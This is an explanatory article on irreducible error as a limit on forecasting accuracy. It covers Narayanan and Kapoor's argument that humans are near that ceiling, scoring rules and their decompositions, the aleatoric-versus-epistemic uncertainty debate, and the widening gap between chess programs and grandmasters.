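# Irreducible error as a limit on human and AI performance

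## The claim that many human skills are near their ceiling

Irreducible error is the expected error that remains when a forecaster uses a given set of information as well as possible. It exists because many outcomes depend partly on chance, and some of the other facts that determine them are unavailable at the time of the forecast. The rest of the forecaster's error is reducible, meaning that better reasoning or a better model could remove it. For example, a doctor who overlooks a plain fracture on an X-ray makes a reducible error. But if a doctor correctly estimates the risk of a complication at 2%, the complication may still occur, and more thought about the same medical file could not have predicted it.

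Irreducible error puts a ceiling on accuracy, and that ceiling is the same for a person, a committee and a computer working from the same information. The concept has become part of a dispute about AI because, if people already perform close to the ceiling at some task, even a far more capable machine cannot do that task much better.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that irreducible error is high in many important tasks and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, likens AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a coming superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast these tasks with chess, where programs are so much stronger than people that a player teamed with one can hardly do better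 than defer to it. They attribute this gap to the fast calculation in long sequences that chess rewards, which people do badly, and they expect few real-world cognitive tasks to be like chess in this way.

"AI as Normal Technology" offers two test cases. One is forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, where it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. The relevant comparison is therefore with a practised group using something like a spreadsheet, and outperforming the average voter or a television pundit would not disprove the prediction.

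The other test case is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor call the self-interest condition critical and say that people often underrate it. They cite an evaluation of language models in which some subjects had nothing at stake and only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others stood to lose a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity voluntarily. Doing well on such tests does not show that an AI system could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

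The claim is imprecise, as they partly acknowledge. They are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters (explained below) or limited patience in persuaders. They also don't quantify "meaningfully". The whole essay presents their view of the median outcome, without probabilities, for a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025, and they decline to look further ahead than that.

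### From computer vision to crime prediction

The idea predates the essay, and Narayanan has credited it to an online comment that he read in 2018 or 2019 and could never find again. The commenter argued that complex models help where irreducible error is low, as in computer vision, because there is an intricate pattern to learn and little noise to hide it. Where irreducible error is high, they do little better than a simple model such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a few facts into a probability. Narayanan came to think that much of the confusion about AI, including the belief that it could predict crime accurately, comes from not understanding this.

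In a November 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan contrasted perception with the prediction of social outcomes. Two photographs of faces either show the same person or they do not, so a program with enough examples and computing power can learn to tell. But when a court asks whether a defendant will offend again, the answer does not yet exist. His evidence included a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS used 137 facts about a defendant and was right about 65% of the time. A logistic regression using only age and number of prior offences was right about 67% of the time, which is not a meaningful difference given the margins of error. Narayanan placed tasks such as spam detection and essay grading between perception and social outcomes. Some error will persist in these tasks because reasonable people disagree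 about the correct answer.

A year later he and the sociologist Matthew Salganik taught a course on the limits to prediction, which Kapoor took. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* that the class found virtually every attempt to forecast the social world ran into strong limits, whatever the method. The one apparent exception was a set of papers in which AI far outperformed older methods at predicting civil wars, but that advantage vanished once Narayanan and Kapoor corrected errors in the papers. They took the pattern as very strong evidence of inherent limits. It is certainly evidence that known methods fail on the data collected so far, but it is harder to infer from past failures how much a new method or richer data might gain.

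Another gap between the two arguments is that the 2019 talk compared complex models with simple formulas, while the 2025 essay compares AI with people. In his notes to the slides, Narayanan observed that in many domains simple formulas predict better than experts with years of training, because human judgement is noisy and different experts give very different answers to the same case. An expert working alone is therefore often some way below the ceiling. The qualifications in the forecasting prediction seem to address this, since averaging the views of a team cancels much of the noise and a simple tool can supply the formula.

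Narayanan later divided the limits to human abilities into three kinds. His World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list them with an example of each: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). The slide adds only the thesis that most tasks are not like chess, but a plausible reading is that the kinds differ in what holds people back. Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, and a faster machine can calculate more. Medical researchers lack facts that nobody has yet discovered, and they have to run trials to find them, however clever they are. Writers may be limited by the task itself, if prose cannot get much better past a certain quality. The slide doesn't mention geopolitical forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute its errors to chance, so it presumably belongs with the intrinsic limits,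 though a forecaster who cannot know what a head of state has privately decided also lacks knowledge.

### How to grade a forecast

Testing any of this requires a way to score forecasters, and counting correct answers is not enough. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example that a record of 100% is unimpressive if every question is about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Serious forecasters instead make probability forecasts, which assign a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, to an event that someone can later check. For the same essay, a human forecaster gave a 5–10% chance that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. A single forecast like this is nearly impossible to grade. If the rate does halve, the forecaster may have been wrong, or may have been right that it was unlikely.

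Over many forecasts the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates, in separate elections, an 80% chance, and one wins while the other loses. The win contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the loss contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for a mean of 0.34. A forecaster who said 50% both times would have scored 0.25.

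A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Poor calibration can also be easy to correct. If the events to which someone gives 90% happen only 80% of the time, a colleague can improve the scores by reading each "90%" as "80%", without knowing anything about politics. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how to treat calibration. An AI system that beat a team of forecasters only by making that correction would hardly have shown a deeper understanding of world events.

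A superforecaster is someone whose measured record is among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the work of the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasters' accuracy in the 1980s. Someone whose error score averages 0.15 over several hundred questions, when the field averages 0.25, would be a candidate. The record must cover many questions because luck has a large effect on the results of short contests. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, has about fifty questions. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the people in its top ten in spring 2026 were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

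In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Strictly, the price reflects the chance that the event will satisfy the contract's written terms, which can differ from how an ordinary reader would understand the question.

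### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

If a bent coin lands heads on 70% of tosses, a forecaster who knows only this should always call heads, and she will be wrong 30% of the time. If she instead called heads at random on 70% of tosses, she would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) rather than 70%.

She should forecast a 70% chance of heads before every toss. Her Brier score is then 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is all irreducible error, because no other forecast has a lower expected score. Always forecasting 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and always forecasting 100% gives 0.30.

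An ordinary person who has watched a hundred tosses and counted 66 heads might forecast 66% from then on, for an expected score of 0.2116. The perfect forecaster's score is less than one per cent better, and greater intelligence would not widen the gap without new information about the tosses. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a good team of human forecasters is about this close to the best possible forecaster of elections.

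The coin's 70% probability is given, but nobody knows the true chance that a government will fall, so nobody can work out the best achievable score from a table of forecasters' scores. An average of 0.21 could come from a perfect forecaster of bent coins or from a mediocre forecaster of events that a better one could have predicted with near certainty.

### Whether there is a ceiling, how near it is, and what follows

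The existence of a ceiling is the least disputed part of the claim. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, but its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, agrees that some domains contain error that nobody can remove. The ceiling can move, though. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, that they never meant it was permanently fixed, since better polling, for instance, improves election forecasts. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues more generally that better measurement and modelling can reduce some of the error considered irreducible. For example, someone filming the bent coin with a high-speed camera would face a different ceiling from someone without one.

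The two camps disagree about how close people are to the ceiling. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, and cites the history of forecasting. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, while one in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters and one in 2020 would have chosen teams of them. Each guess would have been too low, so the next one may not be reliable either. This is a good reason not to infer a ceiling from the best performance so far, but it doesn't show how much room is left, because forecasters could also keep improving as they approached a limit. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting may be small.

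In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that rising human performance is central to their thesis, because human ability includes mastery of tools. They expect a near-tie because forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so trained teams with simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data. This is a substantive claim that could be false. But they also say that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison, which makes a test harder to design, because a draw proves less about humans if their team can use more AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critical response, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, however, reports that the best bots and the best people were too close to tell apart in mid-2026, which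 is consistent with AI either levelling off at the ceiling or being on its way past it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if people are close to the ceiling, so that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, keeping control of those systems becomes a much more tractable problem. One could accept their claims about forecasting accuracy and still doubt this conclusion, because AI can also have an advantage in speed and cost. The AI forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

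## How prediction error divides into a reducible and an irreducible part

Forecasting 66% for the bent coin, when the true chance of heads was 70%, raised the expected Brier score by 0.0016, the square of the 0.04 difference between the forecast and the true chance. For any event and any forecast, the expected score is the sum of a part that the forecaster cannot change and the square of the difference between her forecast and the true chance. Other common measures of error divide in a similar way.

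### Brier score

In this section, p is the true probability of an event and q is the forecast (the earlier formula used p for the forecast). The true probability here is the probability someone would reach by making the best possible use of an information set, which is everything a forecaster knows or can look up at the time.

With probability p the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and she scores q². Her expected score is therefore

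p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p². The irreducible error is p(1 − p). It does not contain q, so no forecast can change it. It equals 0.25 for an event with even odds, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and zero for a certainty. The reducible error is (q − p)², which is zero only if the forecast equals the true probability.

Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which exactly doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question, as *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) notes. The coin's floor of 0.21 would then appear as 0.42.

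### Squared error for quantities

Forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, divide into three parts. Let y be the temperature that occurs and f the average temperature on all days that look the same to the forecaster. The difference between them, ε, is noise. It averages zero and has variance σ². Let g be the forecast. Forecasts vary too, between experts and between programs trained on different samples of past days. If m is the average of these forecasts, then

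y − g = ε + (f − m) + (m − g)

Squaring this and taking the average leaves only the squares of the three terms. The cross terms vanish because ε has nothing to do with the forecast, and because ε and m − g both average zero. So

expected squared error = σ² + (m − f)² + Var(g)

Expected squared error is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Suppose the temperature varies around 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, while a panel's forecasts average 21°C with a standard deviation of 3°C. The expected squared error of one panel member is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Averaging nine members whose errors are independent cuts the variance from 9 to 1 and the total to 6. Adding more members cannot bring the total below 5 unless the bias is also corrected, and even then the noise keeps it from falling below 4.

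*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives two reasons a learning program can have reducible error. The program may use the wrong type of model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, or it may have too little data to find the best model of that type. A model that is too rigid mostly produces bias, and too little data mostly produces variance.

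The Brier score is a squared error in which the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the same division applies to it. For an event with probability p, the noise is p(1 − p). If each forecaster in a group gives a probability q, the average of (q − p)² over the group is their squared bias plus their variance. Averaging the group's probabilities removes the variance but can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

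### Log loss

Another common measure, log loss, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, writes its expected value as

expected log loss = H(Y | I) + E[D(p ‖ q)]

Y is the outcome, I is the information set and E is an average over cases. H(Y | I) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains once I is known. For a single yes-or-no event it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast q is from the true probability p. For a yes-or-no event it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when q = p.

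For the coin, the entropy is 0.6109, and a forecast of 66% adds a divergence of 0.0036. In practice, log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats overconfidence. Always forecasting a 100% chance of heads gives a poor Brier score but an infinite expected log loss, because the coin will sometimes land tails.

Catt defines forecastability as the largest improvement that anyone with the information set could make over a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen. Under log loss, it equals the mutual information between the outcome and the information set. A more complex model or a faster computer can bring a forecaster closer to this maximum but cannot increase it.

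The link with mutual information is exact only for log loss, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) derives the division into a floor and an excess for any loss function. The floor is given by the spread in the outcomes themselves. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) splits the excess further into bias and variance for every strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probability.

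### Right and wrong answers

Many tests ask for an answer rather than a probability and count the mistakes. The lowest possible rate of mistakes is the Bayes error rate. To attain it, a forecaster chooses the likeliest answer in every case, and she is then wrong whenever a less likely answer turns out to be correct:

Bayes error rate = E[1 − max P(y | x)]

Here x is what the forecaster knows about a case, and the maximum is over the possible answers y. For a yes-or-no question, the expression in brackets is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The coin's Bayes error rate is 30%.

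Catt also cites Fano's inequality, which connects this floor to entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With M possible answers and H bits of uncertainty remaining, the error rate is at least (H − 1)/log₂M. If sixteen teams enter a tournament and three bits of uncertainty remain about the winner, nobody can expect to name the winner more than half the time.

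Counting mistakes misses a good deal of forecasting skill. A forecaster who gives an event 51% and one who gives it 99% both answer "yes", so they make the same mistakes. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that the rate of mistakes above the Bayes rate has no clean division into bias and variance. For example, a panel's forecasts might centre on 40% for an event with a true probability of 90%. If every member says exactly 40%, they all answer "no" and are wrong 90% of the time. If their forecasts are widely scattered, some of them answer "yes", so variance lowers the panel's average error rate, although it always adds to squared error.

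### Why large differences in skill look small

Suppose half the questions in a tournament have a true probability of 50% and the other half 90%. The irreducible error is the average of 0.25 and 0.09, or 0.17. A forecaster who is off by 20 percentage points on every question adds 0.2² = 0.04 and scores 0.21. One who is off by 10 points adds 0.01 and scores 0.18.

| Forecast on the 50% questions | Forecast on the 90% questions | Expected Brier score |
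|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.17 |

The forecaster who scores 0.21 may know very little. Across all the questions, 70% of the events happen, so someone who knows only that average can forecast 70% every time and be off by exactly 20 points. Knowing every true probability instead would improve the Brier score by only 0.04. Halving the mistakes from 20 points to 10 achieves three-quarters of that improvement, and removing the remaining 10 points improves the score by only 0.01.

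This is because the Brier score squares errors, which keeps the penalty for moderate ones small, and because the irreducible error added to that penalty is much larger and the same for everyone. Luck can then hide the difference between forecasters. In a tournament of fifty such questions, half of each kind and all independent, the perfect forecaster would finish behind the one who says 60% and 80% about one time in five. It would take about 270 questions for the expected gap between them to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

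The gap between scores of 0.21 and 0.17 is small, but it can matter to someone who acts on the forecasts. A trader who believes every event has a 70% chance would pay up to 70 cents for a $1 contract on one of the 50% questions, though the contract is worth 50 cents. She would steadily lose money to anyone who could tell the two kinds of question apart.

In this decomposition, intelligence can only move q closer to p. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that improving an algorithm is worthwhile if its accuracy is well below the limit, but not if it is close to the limit, even when that accuracy is low. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about geopolitical forecasting amounts to saying that (q − p)² is already small for trained teams.

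p reflects the best possible use of the information, with no limit on calculation. For example, the definition of pi determines whether its trillionth decimal digit is even, so p is 0 or 1 and the irreducible error is zero. Most people would give a 50% chance that the digit is even, and their expected error of 0.25 is entirely reducible. When people fall short because they cannot calculate enough, better reasoning could reduce their error a lot.

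### More information lowers the floor

Suppose a government now publishes a document showing that half of the events that had a true probability of 50% have an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance. For a reader of the document, the irreducible error falls from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on each of these questions, and from 0.17 to 0.125 for the whole tournament.

The events are the same, so a forecaster without the document can still do no better than 0.17. A forecaster who has read it but is off by 20 points on every question scores 0.165, which is slightly better than a perfect forecaster who hasn't read it.

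The general result is the law of total variance. If I is the original information and J the addition, then

Var(Y | I) = E[Var(Y | I, J) | I] + Var(E[Y | I, J] | I)

The left side is the irreducible error before anyone learns J. The first term on the right is the average irreducible error afterwards, and the second is the reduction. For a yes-or-no event, the reduction is the variance of the revised probability, so information is valuable to the extent that it changes the forecast, and a document that left every probability at 50% would have no value for this purpose. In the example, the revised probability is 30 points above or below the old one, so its variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the equation becomes 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09.

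A variance can't be negative, so extra information never raises the floor on average, though it can on a single question. If bad news cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, the expected score on that question rises from 0.09 to 0.25, but other news would have pushed the probability towards 100%. Catt proves the corresponding result for log loss and points out that summarizing the evidence can't lower the floor, and raises it if the summary omits anything relevant.

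Irreducible error also depends on how far ahead the forecast is, and it doesn't always rise steadily with time. Catt gives the example of a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle and a forecaster who knows only the current month's value. Compared with using the long-run average, the forecaster can reduce log loss by at most 0.14 units one month ahead and about 0.0004 near six months. The maximum reduction is 0.49 at twelve months, when the same season returns. With an outside indicator that tracked the series six to eight months in advance, the forecaster could also make useful forecasts that far ahead.

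Giving a model more facts about each case can lower its irreducible error without improving its forecasts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the extra facts also make the model harder to fit and increase the amount of data it needs. A program given a hundred facts about each person may therefore forecast less accurately than one given two, because the extra facts raise its reducible error by more than they lower its irreducible error.

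### Three floors under one name

The minimum achievable error depends on what information is assumed to be available, so a claim that some error is irreducible is incomplete without that assumption. People commonly assume one of three sets of information: what the forecaster was actually given, such as the columns of a data set; everything she could obtain with realistic effort; or, the largest, the complete physical state of the world.

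The equations that govern fluid motion are well established, but Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025) show in *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* that incomplete measurements impose a minimum error that no model can beat. They forecast the friction on the wall of a simulated channel from the flow's velocity on two planes parallel to the wall. The complete state of the simulated flow determines what happens next, so the physical minimum error is zero, but the minimum is higher for a forecaster who sees only the two planes. The choice of planes also matters, because two planes close to the wall carry much the same information, and the forecaster can drop either one without losing accuracy.

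The floor for obtainable information is the hardest to determine, because it depends on who is making the prediction and when. A newspaper reader, a party with private polls, and an intelligence agency can obtain different facts about the same election. New instruments and surveys change what each can obtain.

People often confuse error floors that assume different information. Some conclude that no new information could improve a prediction because many methods reach the same accuracy on one data set. Others conclude that a sufficiently intelligent machine could foresee the future because the laws of physics fix it. Even if they do, the error floor would be zero only for a forecaster who knew the complete physical state. Nobody can measure that state, and in many systems small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast.

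The physical floor on error may not be zero. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking forum post, points out that this depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. On the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement results are truly random. In Bohmian mechanics, the exact starting positions of particles determine everything. On the many-worlds view, every result occurs, and an observer just doesn't know which branch of the world she is in. None of the three gives a forecaster a way to learn the result in advance, so settling the matter would not help her.

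The relevant error floor for comparing AI and human forecasters is the one set by obtainable information. Even if a trained team extracts nearly everything useful from its data, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, an AI system that finds relevant documents the team never opened has a lower floor and could forecast more accurately without reasoning any better. Whether this counts as greater intelligence or better information is partly a matter of definition, but the advantage would affect the scores either way.

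### Whether chance and ignorance are different kinds of uncertainty

Many researchers describe the two parts of error in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin word for dice) to chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty to the forecaster's ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would help only with the question about the word.

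People have argued for years about whether this distinction is real. The best argument for it is that it helps people decide what to do next. The source of the uncertainty matters a great deal when people can wait, decline to answer or collect more data, as they often can, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. For example, one coin might be known to be fair, while another's chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. The right forecast for the first toss of either coin is 50%. After ten heads in a row, it is still 50% for the fair coin but about 92% for the other. People can't tell from the initial 50% forecast that watching more tosses would improve their predictions only for the second coin.

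Engineers have a similar reason to keep the terms. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together and interact, and that a reliable analysis has to model both accurately. Bridge builders who are unsure of the strength of their steel can test a sample, but they have to leave a margin for the heaviest load that traffic will ever put on the bridge because they cannot know what it will be.

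Defenders of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty accept that it depends on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (another form of "aleatoric") if she does not. The same uncertainty can therefore change its label when the model changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, and give the example of two groups that overlap when a program has one fact about each case but separate completely when it has a second, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise keeps the two terms while accepting that a richer model can capture structure that a simpler one treats as noise.

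Critics reply that labels that change this easily do more harm than good. The US National Academies raised the problem in a review of guidelines for estimating earthquake hazards. The guidelines recommended separating the two kinds of uncertainty to help analysts communicate and to make them more disciplined and thorough. The reviewers found no clear rationale for the separation and questioned whether users of the estimates need it, given that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analyst chooses.

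Bickford Smith and colleagues find, more broadly, that machine learning researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least half a dozen different quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. These can differ widely, and a model's own estimate of how noisy the world is may be badly wrong. They would replace the two terms with a calculation that requires a measure of loss, a method of learning and a policy for gathering data. The reducible part is then the expected fall in uncertainty if data gathering went on forever.

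The term "epistemic" is no clearer. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two possibilities, which give definite but contradictory answers. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, supports the complaint with a proof. In a simplified version of Young's example, a program must predict how a hidden fair coin landed, and all its training data come from tosses of other coins. Under the standard mathematical measure, all the uncertainty is epistemic, because seeing the hidden coin would remove it. By the standard definition, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove, but more tosses of other coins would remove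 none of it. The measure and the definition therefore contradict each other.

Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data one can collect, and divides uncertainty into three kinds instead of two. Some is due to chance, some would shrink with more data of the same sort, and some would shrink only with data from a different source. Political forecasting plausibly involves all three. A single local trial of a new voting system might reveal much more about how people will vote under it than results from a hundred more elections under the old one.

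The example also shows a weakness in a common method of measuring ignorance, which is to train several neural networks and see how much they disagree. Well-trained networks would all give the hidden coin a 50% chance of heads, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that there was nothing left to learn. For the same reason, agreement among several AI forecasters doesn't show that they have reached the lowest error possible with obtainable information.

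The critics have the stronger argument about what the terms mean, but their own proposals still address the question the defenders care about, which is how much a forecaster could gain from more data. Defining irreducible error relative to a stated information set avoids most of the dispute, because no one has to decide whether the remaining error is due to chance or ignorance.

Dividing prediction error into reducible and irreducible parts requires a judgement about how much the model is missing, and that judgement can be wrong. *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2014) points out that comparing a model with observations can expose errors in how it represents uncertainty as well as in its account of the system. A similar check applies to claims about human forecasters. If a newcomer with the same information scores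 better over enough questions to rule out luck, some of the error that people had attributed to chance was reducible. If no newcomer does, the older forecasters may have reached the lowest possible error, or everyone may be missing the same thing.

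## Chess and other games, where AI had room to pull ahead

Chess is Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a task where machines are far better than people. A player choosing a move faces no irreducible error, because the rules leave nothing to chance and both players see the whole board. Every position therefore has a fixed value under perfect play, which is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Like the trillionth digit of pi, this value follows from facts everyone already has, so finding it takes more calculation, not more information. Nobody has worked out the value of the starting position or expects to soon.

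Anyone predicting the winner of a game between two people faces irreducible error, because nobody can foresee exactly when a tired player will overlook a threat. Computers are superhuman at choosing moves, but that would not make them nearly as good at predicting who will win human tournaments.

### Measuring the distance from perfect play

When few pieces remain, anyone can check a move against perfect play using an endgame tablebase, a database that records whether each position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, is won, lost or drawn. A program builds the tablebase by listing all the checkmates and working backwards. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move reaches a position that is won for the opponent. When no more positions qualify, the rest are draws. A move that turns a won position into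 a drawn one is a proven mistake, however strong the player who made it. This method can't cover the whole game, because the 32 pieces at the start allow far too many positions.

For whole games, players use Elo ratings, which measure strength by results against other players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one, so someone who keeps beating the formula's predictions rises until they fit.

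The two best human players in March 2026, Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, had ratings of 2840 and 2810, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Chess programs are rated on separate lists, and on one of these, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a program passed 3600 for the first time in May 2023. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the program Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. These ratings differ by 264 points for the same program, so ratings from different lists are clearly not interchangeable. If Stockfish's 3829 and Carlsen's 2840 were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 150 games and no wins. The true gap could be quite different, because the programs earned their ratings against each other.

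Ratings also become uninformative when one side wins almost every game. Stockfish's developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, so a match on equal terms would reveal little about the size of the gap. A better measure is the handicap at which both sides score 50%, with the stronger side starting without some of its pieces.

Comparing handicaps requires a common unit. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) who works on programs for handicap games, proposes one in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). If starting without one particular pawn is a handicap of 1, he estimates that starting without a knight is about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. He regards the values beginners learn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, as endgame values.

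### From one pawn to a rook

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. The machines' lead was narrow at first, and three matches between leading players and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in ties. In 2006, a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in the last major match on equal terms.

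Programs then began starting games with less material than their human opponents. In March 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each one without a different pawn, and won 5.5–2.5. ChessBase's *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* reports that Rybka then beat Joel Benjamin 4.5–3.5 and drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili, also at pawn odds. Rybka lost 4.5–3.5 to Vadim Milov, who avoided complicated tactics where he could, according to ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match*.

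By 2015 Komodo, then the top-rated chess program, was playing grandmasters with a handicap of two pawns, as ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015) describes. A knight was still too large a handicap several years later, when Komodo lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon, according to the forum discussion *Stockfish Handicap Matches*.

This changed in 2024. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March David Navara comfortably beat Leela, an open-source program based on a neural network, when it played without a knight. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost heavily to a version with a network trained specially for handicap games. The table covers only the blitz games from those two matches, which gave each player three minutes plus two seconds a move.

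| Date | Opponent | Leela's missing piece | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 3 minutes | 1.5–4.5 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 3 minutes | 8–2 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
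| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |

Kaufman (2025) describes Nakamura's matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and adds that Nakamura drew a third, even faster match in which Leela started without its queen. Kaufman posted Caruana's result in another forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Blass (2025) argues there that very fast chess is practically a different game, because moving a mouse quickly does not matter when players have an hour.

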